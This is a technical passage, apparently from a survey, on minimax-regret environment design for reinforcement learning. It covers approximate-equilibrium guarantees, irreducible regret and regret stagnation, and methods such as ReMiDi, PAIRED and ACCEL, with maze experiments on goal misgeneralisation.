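When every tolerance is zero, the first line of containments becomes Equil(0, 0) ⊆ Exact(0) ⊆ Equil(0, 0), so these two sets are equal. If η is 0, the second line similarly gives Rule(0, λ) = Exact(0). All three definitions then select exactly the policies that minimise worst-case regret. Setting ε to 0 alone is not enough. For example, a rule that always plays the maze with the cheese in the corner has a large η, and the mouse that always runs to the corner is exactly optimal against it.

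Equivalences of this kind appear elsewhere in adversarial training, often for exact solutions only. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, study language models that learn from human preferences between pairs of responses. Their adversary picks a reward model that fits the preference data but gives the language model's own responses a low score. The original problem is to find the best policy against this adversary. In the reversed problem, where the reward model is chosen first, the best policy has a known formula and the game reduces to minimising a single loss. They prove that, under certain conditions on the class of reward models, the policy from an exact solution of the reversed problem also solves the original one. The theorem does not bound how much worse the policy can be if training only nearly minimises the loss. The containments give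 that kind of bound for minimax regret.

### The guarantees

When the policy sees the level, its worst-case regret also limits the average return it can lose in deployment. Combining this with the containments gives three guarantees:

| Definition | Requirement on the adversary | Most the policy can lose under any deployment distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Exact adversary | Always finds the worst case | ε |
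| Equilibrium | Within δ of the worst case against this policy | ε + δ |
| Response rule | Within η of the worst case against every policy | ε + η |

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.03, for instance, the mouse loses at most 0.05 of average return wherever the cheese is during deployment, as long as the mazes belong to the level space. The two sides' errors add rather than multiply, so a slightly worse adversary makes the guarantee slightly worse.

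### Whether the bound can be reached

A small game shows that ε + δ cannot be improved in general. The game and its figures follow directly from the definitions and are not from Abdel Sadek and colleagues. There are two levels, common and rare, with a best return of 1 in each. Every policy gets 1 in the common level. In the rare level, a policy makes a mistake with probability x, in which case it gets 0. The adversary gives the rare level weight q.

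The average regret is q times x. The worst case for the policy is q = 1, which gives a worst-case regret of x. The adversary's shortfall is therefore x − qx, or (1 − q)x. Let q = 0.4 and x = 0.05. Then

average regret on the adversary's levels = 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02,

shortfall of the adversary = 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03,

worst-case regret = 0.05.

The pair is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.03, and the worst-case regret is exactly ε + δ. The same construction works for any positive tolerances ε and δ that sum to at most 1, with x = ε + δ and q = ε/(ε + δ).

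The response-rule bound can also be reached, but only if the adversary adjusts its weight to the policy. Suppose it plays the rare level with weight 1 − 0.03/x when x is above 0.03, and never plays it otherwise. Its shortfall is then at most 0.03 against every policy, so η = 0.03. In this respect it resembles a search that cannot detect the last 0.03 of regret. The average regret it imposes on a policy with x above 0.03 is x − 0.03. At ε = 0.02, x can therefore be as high as 0.05, which again equals the sum of the tolerances, ε + η.

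### Domain randomisation as a weak adversary

Domain randomisation also fits the response-rule definition, with a rule that returns the same training distribution for every policy. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) similarly classes it as a degenerate case of its framework, in which one component generates levels and another chooses which to replay. Domain randomisation generates levels at random and replays none.

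In the two-level game, this means fixing q. The shortfall (1 − q)x is largest for a policy that always fails in the rare level, so η = 1 − q. The next table compares the bound with the largest worst-case regret that a policy can have when ε = 0.02. These figures are also calculated from the definitions.

| Fixed weight q on the rare level | η | Bound ε + η | Largest possible worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
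| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

At q = 0.01 the bound guarantees nothing, since regret can never exceed 1. This is appropriate, because the corner-running mouse is within the tolerance. At q = 0.5 the additive bound is still 0.52. But a policy with an average regret of at most 0.02 satisfies 0.5x ≤ 0.02, so x is at most 0.04, which makes the additive bound 13 times too high.

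This is because η is the adversary's largest shortfall against any policy. At q = 0.5, the shortfall reaches 0.5 only against a policy that always fails in the rare level, and that policy's average regret of 0.5 would never pass a tolerance of 0.02. Against a policy with x = 0.04, the shortfall is just 0.02. The equilibrium definition uses 0.02 because δ applies only to the policy at hand, and the resulting bound of 0.02 + 0.02 is exact.

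An adversary like this one misses a constant fraction of the regret rather than a constant amount, and a multiplicative tolerance describes it better. Suppose the policy sees the level and the adversary always achieves at least a fraction κ of the worst-case regret, so that

G(π, λ(π)) ≥ κ W(π) for all π.

If the policy's average regret on the adversary's levels is at most ε, its worst-case regret is at most ε/κ. In the two-level game κ equals q, so the bound is 0.04 at q = 0.5. For domain randomisation over many levels, κ may be far too small for the bound to be useful. But an adversary that reacts to the policy can have a κ near 1 no matter how rare the worst level is in the original distribution, which is the main reason to train against one.

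### Mixing an adversary with random levels

Jiang and colleagues analyse a case between domain randomisation and full adversarial training, in which a regret-maximising adversary picks the level with probability p and a random generator picks it otherwise. They prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1, the policy's worst-case regret at an exact equilibrium of this game is within 2(1 − p) of the minimum. In terms of the equilibrium definition, the adversary's error δ is 0 and the policy's error ε is 2(1 − p), because the policy optimises for the mixture instead of for the adversary's levels alone.

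At p = 0.5, the replay rate in their maze experiments, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. They fix this by using random levels only to estimate regret and training the policy only on levels the adversary selects. The policy then learns from half as many episodes, but the term 2(1 − p) disappears. With the same number of policy updates, the modified method did better on unfamiliar test mazes than the version that also trained on random levels.

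If the policy sees the level, the mixture is less harmful than the bound implies. The adversary plays the worst level with probability p, so the average regret on the mixture is at least pW(π). A policy with average regret of at most ε therefore has worst-case regret of at most ε/p, which is 0.04 when ε = 0.02 and p = 0.5. This is the multiplicative bound with κ = p, and it gives a worst-case regret of 0 at an exact equilibrium.

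The bound of Jiang and colleagues also covers policies that must act without seeing the level, and for these policies a loss of this order can occur. In their example, two specialists each get a return of 1 in one special level and 0 everywhere else. Two generalists each get slightly over p in one special level and slightly over p/2 in a large number of ordinary levels. Suppose p is 0.5 and the adversary chooses the two special levels equally often. A specialist then averages about 0.25 in training, and a generalist averages slightly more because its modest returns in ordinary levels raise its average on the random levels. Training therefore settles on the generalists. Tossing a coin between them has a regret of almost 0.75 in either special level, whereas tossing a coin between the specialists would have limited worst-case regret to 0.5.

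### A response rule with a computable tolerance

For most adversaries, η is unknown. An exception is the idealised adversary in the work of Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. It chooses a distribution over a finite set of N levels to maximise

average regret + τ × entropy,

where entropy measures how widely the distribution spreads over the levels, and τ sets how much spreading counts. The entropy term stops the adversary from putting all its weight on one level, since the policy needs several levels to learn from at each update. It also gives the adversary's problem a single best solution that gradient methods can find.

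Monette and colleagues do not calculate η for this adversary, but a short argument does. Putting all the weight on the worst level gives an average regret of W(π) and an entropy of 0. The adversary's chosen distribution scores at least as well on the combined objective, and its entropy is at most log N. Its average regret is therefore at least W(π) − τ log N, so

η ≤ τ log N.

With 1,000 levels and τ = 0.01, η is at most about 0.07. (The convergence proof also gives every level a small minimum probability, which adds slightly to this figure.)

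The pattern of errors is the opposite of that in domain randomisation with a fixed q. If one level has a regret of 1 and the other 999 have none, the adversary puts nearly all its weight on the bad level. If the bad level has a regret of only 0.05, its weight drops to about 0.13, and the weighted average regret is about 0.006, roughly an eighth of the worst case. An additive tolerance suits this adversary because the adversary detects large regrets almost perfectly but small ones poorly. A smaller τ makes it more accurate, but the proven bound on the number of training steps tends to infinity as τ approaches 0.

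Monette and colleagues point out that the guarantees of Dennis and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues hold only if training reaches an equilibrium, which nothing ensures. To address this gap, their own algorithm updates the adversary much faster than it updates the policy. They prove that at least one of the policies it passes through is *ε-stationary*, meaning that the gradient of the policy's worst-case objective has a length below ε. This ε is a different tolerance from the one in the three definitions. The mouse that gets both necessary turns wrong is ε-stationary for every positive ε, although its regret is 1.

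The adversary's objective, by contrast, is concave, so a distribution that no small step would improve is close to the best one overall. The convergence theorem thus gives a usable tolerance for the adversary but only a local one for the policy. Monette and colleagues relaxed the theorem's assumptions in their experiments because following them made performance worse. On the hardest solvable mazes of one benchmark, the modified version trained on true regret did clearly better than the other methods they tested, but the theorem does not cover this version.

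### Using the definitions as an error budget

When the policy sees the level, the worst-case regret of a trained policy splits into two parts:

W(π) = average regret on the adversary's levels + the adversary's shortfall against π.

The equation holds exactly because the shortfall is defined as the difference between the other two quantities. If a designer can accept a worst-case regret of 0.05 and the policy's average regret on the adversary's levels is 0.02, the shortfall can be at most 0.03. Training the policy further on the same levels can reduce regret by at most 0.02, so if the shortfall is 0.2, it is better to work on improving the adversary.

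Which definition to use depends on what training produces. If two networks learn together and the run ends with one policy and one distribution of levels, the equilibrium definition applies directly. The response-rule definition suits an adversary that starts a new search after each policy update. A designer who only wants a guarantee for the final policy can replace η with the adversary's shortfall against that policy. The exact-adversary definition suits stating a requirement or comparing policies from different training methods, because its ε refers to the true worst case. Values of ε measured on different adversaries' levels are not comparable.

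The first part of the budget can be measured by freezing the policy and the adversary's distribution, drawing levels from that distribution, and averaging the regret. If the regret of each episode lies between 0 and 1, the average over 10,000 independent episodes is within about 0.014 of the true one with 95% probability. Calculating regret requires the best achievable return in each level, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute for their mazes with a graph algorithm.

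Measured regret alone can be misleading. Suppose the mouse fails in the rare level with probability 0.1 throughout training, while the adversary's weight on that level drops from 1 to 0.2. The measured regret falls from 0.1 to 0.02, so the mouse appears to improve on the training curve. But its worst-case regret is still 0.1. The measured regret fell only because the adversary's shortfall grew from 0 to 0.08.

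It is therefore also useful to record the weight on rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tracked how often their adversaries played distinguishing levels. The share was generally higher than in the underlying training distribution, except in the keys-and-chests environment when the adversary had to estimate the best return from past episodes. This check needs a known proxy goal, so it is mainly useful in experiments. A large share also does not guarantee low worst-case regret, because regret could still be high on a single distinguishing level that the adversary seldom plays.

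The shortfall can usually be bounded only from below. If a separate search finds a maze where the policy's regret is 0.3, and the average regret on the adversary's levels is 0.02, the shortfall is at least 0.28. A search that finds no such maze doesn't give an upper bound. The shortfall within a finite set of levels is easier to calculate, since the algorithm of Monette and colleagues scores every level in the set at each iteration. It is the highest score minus the weighted average, up to errors in the scores. This calculation leaves out levels outside the set.

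## Policies that cannot tell which level they are in

A policy that can tell which level it is in can in principle have zero regret in every level, so low worst-case regret limits how much it can lose in deployment. If two levels look the same but require different actions, no policy can have zero regret in both, and this guarantee weakens. Even a policy that exactly minimises worst-case regret may then do badly in levels it could solve.

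### Cheese on the left or on the right

Suppose there are three levels. In two of them, the mouse stands at the junction of the earlier two-armed maze, with the cheese on the left in one level and on the right in the other. The third level is an ordinary maze that the mouse recognises at once and can solve. The best return is 1 in each level. (The example and its figures follow from the definitions and do not come from the papers.)

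Let x be the probability that the mouse goes left at the junction, and y the probability that it reaches the cheese in the third level. The mouse's regret is 1 − x if the cheese is on the left, x if the cheese is on the right, and 1 − y in the third level. Since x and 1 − x cannot both be below 0.5, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.5. The mouse achieves it by tossing a fair coin at the junction, as long as y is at least 0.5. An adversary that plays the two junction levels equally often gives every policy an average regret of 0.5, so min-max and max-min are both 0.5.

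Now suppose the mouse has to be deterministic, so that x and y are each 0 or 1. Whichever arm it always searches, the cheese may be in the other one, so min-max is 1. If the adversary commits to a distribution first, the mouse can search the likelier arm, and the adversary does best by making the arms equally likely. Max-min is therefore still 0.5. The difference,

Δ = min-max − max-min,

is the *minimax gap*, here 0.5.

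Hiding the level does not by itself create a gap between the minimax and maximin values. Von Neumann's minimax theorem rules one out if both sides have finitely many pure strategies and can randomise over them, and *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) applies the theorem to expected regret. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) studies policies that see the state but not which of several environments they are in. If policies can randomise and remember what has happened, the best probability of success that a policy can guarantee in every environment equals the best probability of success under the least favourable prior over the environments. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) has a similar result for regret with unknown partners, where the minimax-regret policy is also optimal under the worst-case prior.

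A gap can appear when mixtures of the permitted policies are not themselves permitted, as when only deterministic policies are allowed. Neural networks raise the same difficulty. Monette and colleagues point out that the minimax theorem does not cover ordinary environment-design training, because the objective is not convex in the network's weights. The problem also arises in statistics. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) allows a restricted set of decision rules, but notes that the approach based on Bayes' rule is generally unavailable under such a restriction.

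### What the gap does to the approximate definitions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues introduce the minimax gap for infinite level spaces, where an equilibrium may not exist. The same derivation works for a restricted set of policies. Only the containments that involve equilibria change:

Exact(ε) ⊆ Equil(ε + Δ, ε + Δ), and Equil(ε, δ) ⊆ Exact(ε + δ − Δ)

Rule(ε, λ) ⊆ Equil(ε + η + Δ, ε + η + Δ), and Equil(ε, δ) ⊆ Rule(ε + δ − Δ + η, λ)

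The minus sign means that a larger gap Δ gives a tighter guarantee for equilibria. The regret of a policy in an approximate equilibrium is within ε of that of the best reply to some distribution, and the best reply's regret is at most max-min, which is Δ below min-max. But an approximate equilibrium exists only if ε + δ is at least Δ, so a larger gap also requires a looser approximation.

Suppose a deterministic mouse always goes left and the adversary plays both junction levels equally often. No other policy does better against this distribution, so ε is 0. The adversary could raise the regret from 0.5 to 1 by always putting the cheese on the right, so δ is 0.5. The mouse is still exactly optimal among deterministic policies, because 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the δ of 0.5 is not a sign of poor training. More training cannot improve the mouse's worst case unless it is allowed to randomise.

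### Irreducible regret

Let regret in each level now compare the policy with the best *permitted* policy for that level. The *irreducible regret* of a distribution Λ is the lowest average regret that any single permitted policy achieves on it:

I(Λ) = min over permitted π of G(π, Λ).

In the example, this is the probability of the less likely arm, because the best reply to a known distribution is to search the more likely arm.

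Regret is irreducible only when the states a policy cannot tell apart have no optimal action in common. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) proves that, for a single decision, irreducible regret is zero exactly when some action is optimal in almost every state consistent with the observations. If both arms held cheese, the mouse would lose nothing by not knowing which junction it was in. When no such action exists, a more accurate representation of the same observations cannot remove the regret.

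With more observations, a policy can sometimes work out which level it is in. In an example from Bordais and Raskin, a player must guess which of two card types has twice as many copies in a deck, and may draw as often as it likes before guessing. If the player starts with a 3/4 probability that the second type is more common, drawing one card of that type raises the probability to 6/7. With enough draws, the chance of a correct guess gets arbitrarily close to 1. Similarly, a mouse with time to look into an arm before choosing could learn which level it is in.

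### The modified guarantee

For a policy that sees the level, average regret equals the shortfall in average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that irreducible regret has to be subtracted when the set of policies is restricted. If π is within ε of the minimax regret W*, the return it loses under a deployment distribution Λ, compared with the best permitted policy for Λ, is

G(π, Λ) − I(Λ)

≤ W(π) − I(Λ), because no distribution causes more regret than the worst one;

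≤ ε + W* − I(Λ), because π is within ε of the minimum.

The guarantee therefore worsens from ε to ε + W* − I(Λ). With randomised policies and no minimax gap, W* is the largest irreducible regret of any distribution, so the added term is the difference between worst-case and deployment irreducible regret. In the example, with randomised policies and ε = 0, it has these values:

| Levels in deployment | Irreducible regret | Added term | Best average return | Lowest average return of an exact minimax-regret policy |
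|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right equally often | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left 90%, right 10% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Only the recognisable maze | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row matters most for generalisation. Any y from 0.5 to 1 gives the same worst-case regret, so an exactly optimal policy may lose half the return in a maze it recognises and could solve. If that maze distinguishes the true goal from a proxy, the policy may pursue the proxy in half its episodes. For deterministic policies, W* is 1, so an exactly optimal policy may fail in the recognisable maze every time.

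### Why training stagnates

Suppose the mouse already tosses a fair coin at the junction. If it reaches the cheese in the recognisable maze less than half the time, its regret there is above 0.5 and the adversary plays that maze. Once it succeeds there more than half the time, the junction levels have the highest regret, and an exact adversary plays only those levels, so the mouse trains only where it cannot improve.

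Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this *regret stagnation* in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their version, the goal is out of sight at one end of a T-shaped corridor, and the agent gets 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. Turning at random has a regret of 1, and no policy can guarantee less. Regret in the ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so a minimax-regret policy need not solve any of them. Chance and the initial network typically determine which of the many minimax-regret policies training produces.

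### The level-perfect refinement

Beukman and colleagues break these ties by solving a sequence of games. Their definition uses *trajectories*, which are histories of observations and actions. A trajectory is *realisable* for a policy and a set of levels if the policy can produce it in at least one of those levels. The refinement works as follows:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax-regret game, and note which levels the adversary plays.
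2. Fix the policy's behaviour on every trajectory that is realisable in those levels. It may change its behaviour on any other trajectory.
3. Find an equilibrium of the game in which the adversary may choose only from the remaining levels and the policy may change only what is not fixed.
4. Add the levels from this equilibrium to the used ones, and repeat until the adversaries have played every level.

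The result is a *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret* policy. In the example, the first game fixes the coin toss at the junction. Only the recognisable maze remains in the second game, and the first game fixed nothing there, so y rises to 1.

Each round leaves regret unchanged in the levels already used and cannot raise the worst-case regret over the others, so the final policy still minimises worst-case regret over all levels. It is also consistent with a policy that acts optimally at every realisable trajectory under some belief about the level, updated by Bayes' rule wherever possible. However, the policy may not have the lowest possible worst-case regret over the remaining levels, because it must repeat its fixed behaviour while a new level looks like an old one, and that behaviour may be suboptimal in the new level.

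A simpler rule would require minimax regret separately at every trajectory, but Beukman and colleagues show that this can break the overall guarantee. In their counterexample, an agent sees a signal that correctly identifies which of two levels it is in 99% of the time, then bets $100 on the level. Betting on the signal earns an average of $98 in either level, out of a possible $100, so the worst-case regret is $2. An agent that recalculates after seeing the signal still considers both levels possible and ignores how unlikely one of them is, so it tosses a coin, which earns nothing on average and has a regret of $100. The refinement avoids this by changing behaviour only on trajectories that earlier games never reach. A LessWrong post, *subagent perfect minimax*, proposes a similar refinement for minimax payoffs, modelled on subgame perfection in game theory, but omits the proofs.

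### ReMiDi

The algorithm *Refining Minimax Regret Distributions* (ReMiDi) trains a policy and an adversary to equilibrium, stores both, and starts a new pair. The combined policy follows the earlier policy on trajectories that can occur in the earlier levels and the new policy on all others. Only episodes that leave the earlier trajectories count for training.

The version that Beukman and colleagues tested makes several approximations. It builds on a replay method from Jiang and colleagues that trains only on stored high-regret levels, and it gives each new adversary an empty store. A level cannot enter the new store if its trajectory completely matches that of a level in an earlier store. The algorithm uses one network throughout and updates it only on the distinguishable parts of each episode. It moves to the next adversary after a fixed amount of training rather than at a verified equilibrium,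 and it uses two to four adversaries instead of continuing until every level has appeared.

### Experiments with irreducible regret

Beukman and colleagues gave the adversary the true regret, or a close substitute in the robotics task, so poor regret estimates probably do not explain the failures. The smallest test has six one-step levels and two actions. When each level has its own observation, ordinary minimax-regret training reaches zero regret on all six. In a second version, the levels form three pairs, and both levels in a pair give the same observation. Calculated from the published rewards, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 1 for one pair and 0.175 for each of the other two. Ordinary training reached the optimum only for the first pair, and the adversary's probability of playing the other four levels fell to zero. ReMiDi reached the optimum for all three pairs.

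In the maze experiments, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, and the test levels were ordinary mazes that did not appear in training. The replay method trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on the test mazes. ReMiDi stopped playing T-mazes after its first stage and solved more of the test mazes. In a variant where the adversary could blank out the agent's observations, the replay method trained almost entirely on blind navigation. It still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi. Training on levels with high irreducible regret can therefore help on other levels that require the same skill.

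The lever game has no such overlap. One of 64 levers is correct, and the agent gets 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In half of the generated levels, the agent cannot see which lever is correct, and the payoffs are ten times larger. Random guessing in those levels has a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret cannot exceed 2 when the correct lever is visible. A policy can therefore pull the wrong lever every time it sees the right one and still be minimax-regret. When the answer was hidden, ReMiDi and the replay method were each correct about once in 64 attempts. When it was visible, ReMiDi was always correct and the replay method failed.

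The robotics test mixes walking under disturbances with levels where the robot must guess a hidden action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The scores are for walking without disturbances, averaged over ten training runs:

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay by regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Replay by lowest return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

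These experiments show that stagnation can happen, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. Beukman and colleagues designed them to have high irreducible regret, and acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those benchmarks, one policy can do well in every level. In others, inaccurate regret estimates may have prevented stagnation, in which case better estimates would make it more likely.

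### Costs and remaining losses

An exact level-perfect policy may require as many games as there are levels, and every theorem assumes that each game reaches equilibrium. Later stages also preserve earlier errors, so if the first stage ends with the mouse going left 60% of the time, that behaviour and its worst-case regret of 0.6 remain. The single network adds the opposite risk, because nothing prevents later updates from disrupting what it learned earlier.

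The algorithm must also determine whether a trajectory could have occurred in an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could do this exactly because their environments are deterministic. For random environments, they suggest making the random seed part of the level or learning a model of which trajectories are likely.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that a refinement of this kind can address the weakened guarantee. In the three-level example, it only partly does so. It removes the loss of 0.5 in the recognisable maze, but if the cheese is on the left 90% of the time in deployment, the refined policy still goes left or right with equal probability and gets 0.5 where 0.9 is possible. Any policy that goes left more often has a higher worst-case regret, so no way of choosing among minimax-regret policies can recover this loss. Recovering it requires information about the deployment distribution.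 An earlier method, SAMPLR, uses this information by training on simulated transitions that follow the true distribution of the hidden parameters. However, it assumes that the adversary's levels cover the same range as that distribution, and Beukman and colleagues point out that this is no longer true once the adversary plays only irreducible levels.

### Later work

Later papers have adopted the diagnosis more than the algorithm. Monette and colleagues, including Beukman, cite stagnation as one reason to doubt regret as a score for levels. Their entropy term keeps some weight on every level, but that weight can be tiny. With τ = 0.01 and a regret of 0.5 in each junction level, the weight on the recognisable maze is only about 0.00002 once its regret has fallen to 0.4. The minimum probability in their convergence proof does more to keep such a maze in training, although a near-optimal policy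 can still perform poorly on a level that is rare enough.

They also use a different score, *learnability*, which is p(1 − p) for a level that the policy solves with probability p. It is highest for levels that the policy solves half the time. They extend it from win-or-lose tasks to other deterministic environments by using the variance of the return. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also selects levels by learnability. This score would lower the priority of the hidden levers, where p is about 1/64, but it does not prevent stagnation in general. A mouse that tosses a coin at the junction solves each junction level half the time, so these levels get the highest possible score, 0.25, even though there is nothing left to learn.

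*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still formulates training as the original minimax-regret game, and cites the guarantee of Dennis and colleagues about solving every solvable level. That guarantee does not cover the two junction levels, because each is solvable alone but no policy reliably solves both.

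## Training against an adversary that estimates regret

An adversary that chooses levels by regret needs the best return available in each level, and finding that return is itself a reinforcement learning problem. FARR, a method by Lanier and colleagues, trains a separate policy for every level whose regret it needs. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation when each policy needs many steps to train. In a hard level, the trained policy may also fall short of the best return, because it never trains on the easier levels that would normally prepare it. Most methods therefore replace the best return with something easier to compute, such as the return of a rival policy or the highest return seen so far.

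### PAIRED

PAIRED, by Dennis and colleagues, uses a rival. It trains three networks: the policy that the designer wants (the *protagonist*), a second policy (the *antagonist*) and an adversary that builds levels. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play it.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's return from the antagonist's return and treats the difference as the protagonist's regret.
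4. The protagonist learns to lower the difference, while the antagonist and the adversary learn to raise it.

The regret estimate is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. It is exact if the antagonist plays the level optimally, and otherwise it is too low by the antagonist's regret. For example, if the best possible return in a maze is 0.9, the antagonist gets 0.6 and the protagonist gets 0.2, the true regret is 0.7 but the estimate is 0.4. If both policies run to the corner, miss the cheese and get 0, the true regret is 0.9 but the estimate is 0. The antagonist then has no reward to learn from, and the adversary gets no reward for choosing that maze again.

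An adversary that maximises true regret tends to start with easy levels. At a discount factor of 0.999, reaching cheese 10 steps away gives a return of 0.991, and reaching cheese 100 steps away gives 0.906. The nearer cheese therefore causes more regret if the mouse finds neither. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) describes the effect as promoting the simplest levels that the policy cannot yet solve.

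PAIRED may also never reach the equilibrium that its guarantee assumes. Dennis and colleagues analysed a game with finitely many deterministic policies, but PAIRED trains stochastic neural network policies. Monette and colleagues argue that the finite game is not a reasonable model of this training and consider an equilibrium unlikely.

### Robust prioritised level replay and ACCEL

Robust prioritised level replay, by Jiang and colleagues, has no network that builds levels. Its adversary is a store of levels, each with an estimate of the policy's regret. In the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, the store holds 4,096 levels, and each training cycle takes one of two forms:

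- In a *generate* cycle, which has probability 2/3, the algorithm samples new levels from the underlying training distribution. The policy plays them without learning from them, and the algorithm estimates its regret.
- In a *replay* cycle, which has probability 1/3, the algorithm picks levels from the store, favouring those with high estimated regret and those it has not picked for a while. The policy trains on them, and the algorithm updates their estimates.

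After each cycle, the store keeps the levels with the highest regret estimates. Standard prioritised level replay also trains the policy during generate cycles. The robust version omits this training to preserve the guarantee at equilibrium.

ACCEL adds editing to replay. After each replay cycle, it makes a series of small random changes to the levels just played, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. It then estimates the policy's regret in the edited levels and stores those with high estimates. This lets it search for hard levels among variations of those it already has, instead of relying only on sampling.

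Both methods require extra episodes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave every method the same number of environment steps for policy updates. In their cheese mazes, a run took about 40 minutes with domain randomisation and 80 minutes with either adversary.

### Two estimators and their bias

Abdel Sadek and colleagues paired both adversaries with two estimators of regret:

*max-latest* = highest return seen so far in the level − current policy's average return in it

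*oracle-latest* = best achievable return in the level − current policy's average return in it

Max-latest works in any environment. Oracle-latest requires an algorithm that solves the level, so it shows what a better estimator could achieve.

In a deterministic environment, the highest return seen cannot exceed the best achievable return, so max-latest is either right or too low. It becomes accurate once the policy has played the level optimally, even by accident. In an environment with chance outcomes, it can also be too high. If every action in a level gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best expected return is 0.5 and no policy has any regret. But after one episode with a return of 1, the estimate for a policy with an average return of 0.5 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that these errors can lead a level generator to overemphasise levels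 where the policy does badly through randomness and overlook informative ones.

The bias is worst when a level is new. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese with probability p, and ignore discounting. In two episodes it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)², and its average return is p in expectation. The expected estimate is therefore

1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p).

The next table extends this calculation, which follows from the definition and is not in the paper, to ten episodes.

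| Probability of reaching the cheese | True regret | Expected estimate after 2 episodes | Expected estimate after 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A level where the mouse almost never succeeds may therefore never enter the store.

This error translates directly into the adversary's shortfall. Suppose the estimates are never too high and the adversary plays the level with the highest one. The true regret there is at least its estimate, which is at least the estimate for the worst level. The shortfall among the levels it has scored is therefore at most

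best achievable return in the worst level − highest return seen in the worst level.

Errors in other levels do not matter. Unfortunately, the worst level is often one where the policy has never done well.

### The three maze environments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods in three environments, all on 13-by-13 grids where each free square becomes a wall with probability 25%.

*Cheese in the Corner* is the familiar example, with the corner as the proxy goal.

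In *Cheese on a Dish*, the maze also contains a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach it. The cheese is on the dish in non-distinguishing levels and elsewhere in distinguishing levels. Reaching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish cannot then collect the cheese. The observation encodes the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which encourages the policy to rely on the dish.

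In *Keys and Chests*, each key opens one chest, and each opened chest gives a reward of 1. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are approximately non-distinguishing, because a good policy needs every key. Levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are mostly distinguishing, because a policy that pursues keys for their own sake wastes time collecting extras. The oracle finds the best return by evaluating all 21,600 relevant orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests.

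The share α of training levels from the distinguishing generator ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. The policy was a feed-forward network based on the IMPALA architecture, and it observed the whole maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves in each update. Each cycle ran 256 copies of the environment for 128 steps. Training lasted 200 million steps in the cheese mazes and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The Cheese in the Corner experiments used eight random seeds.

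They then ran each finished policy for 512 steps in each of 256 distinguishing levels and averaged the return. Some of these levels were unsolvable, so the average return of the policies trained only on distinguishing levels indicates the highest score to expect.

### How rare the distinguishing levels could be

Domain randomisation produced goal misgeneralisation whenever distinguishing levels were too rare. ACCEL with oracle-latest generalised well at every positive α in all three environments:

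| Environment | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed | Lowest positive share tested, where ACCEL with oracle-latest still generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | 0.001% |
| Cheese on a Dish | about 1% | 0.001% |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | 0.001% |

The other combinations mostly fell in between. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. Robust replay with max-latest was the least robust of these methods overall. The policies that failed were still capable. In the cheese mazes, all the policies did well in non-distinguishing levels, and those that scored badly in distinguishing levels often reached the proxy goal. In Keys and Chests, the low-scoring policies carried more keys.

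The adversaries played distinguishing levels more often than the training distribution would, except with max-latest in Keys and Chests. The share of distinguishing levels they played fell as α fell, and such levels were very rare at the lowest α. If each copy of the environment loads one maze per cycle, 200 million steps of domain randomisation cover about 1.6 million mazes, of which only about 16 are distinguishing at α = 0.00001. ACCEL has as many generate cycles as replay cycles on average, so it scores a similar number of new mazes. It must identify one of the few distinguishing mazes and fill its store with edited copies.

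Longer training also reduces the problem, but slowly. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomisation to 1,500 million steps, with three seeds. At α = 0.001, the policy gradually stopped misgeneralising, as expected if more training lowers the tolerance ε. At smaller values of α, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps. The adversaries' advantage is therefore much larger than their doubled running time could explain.

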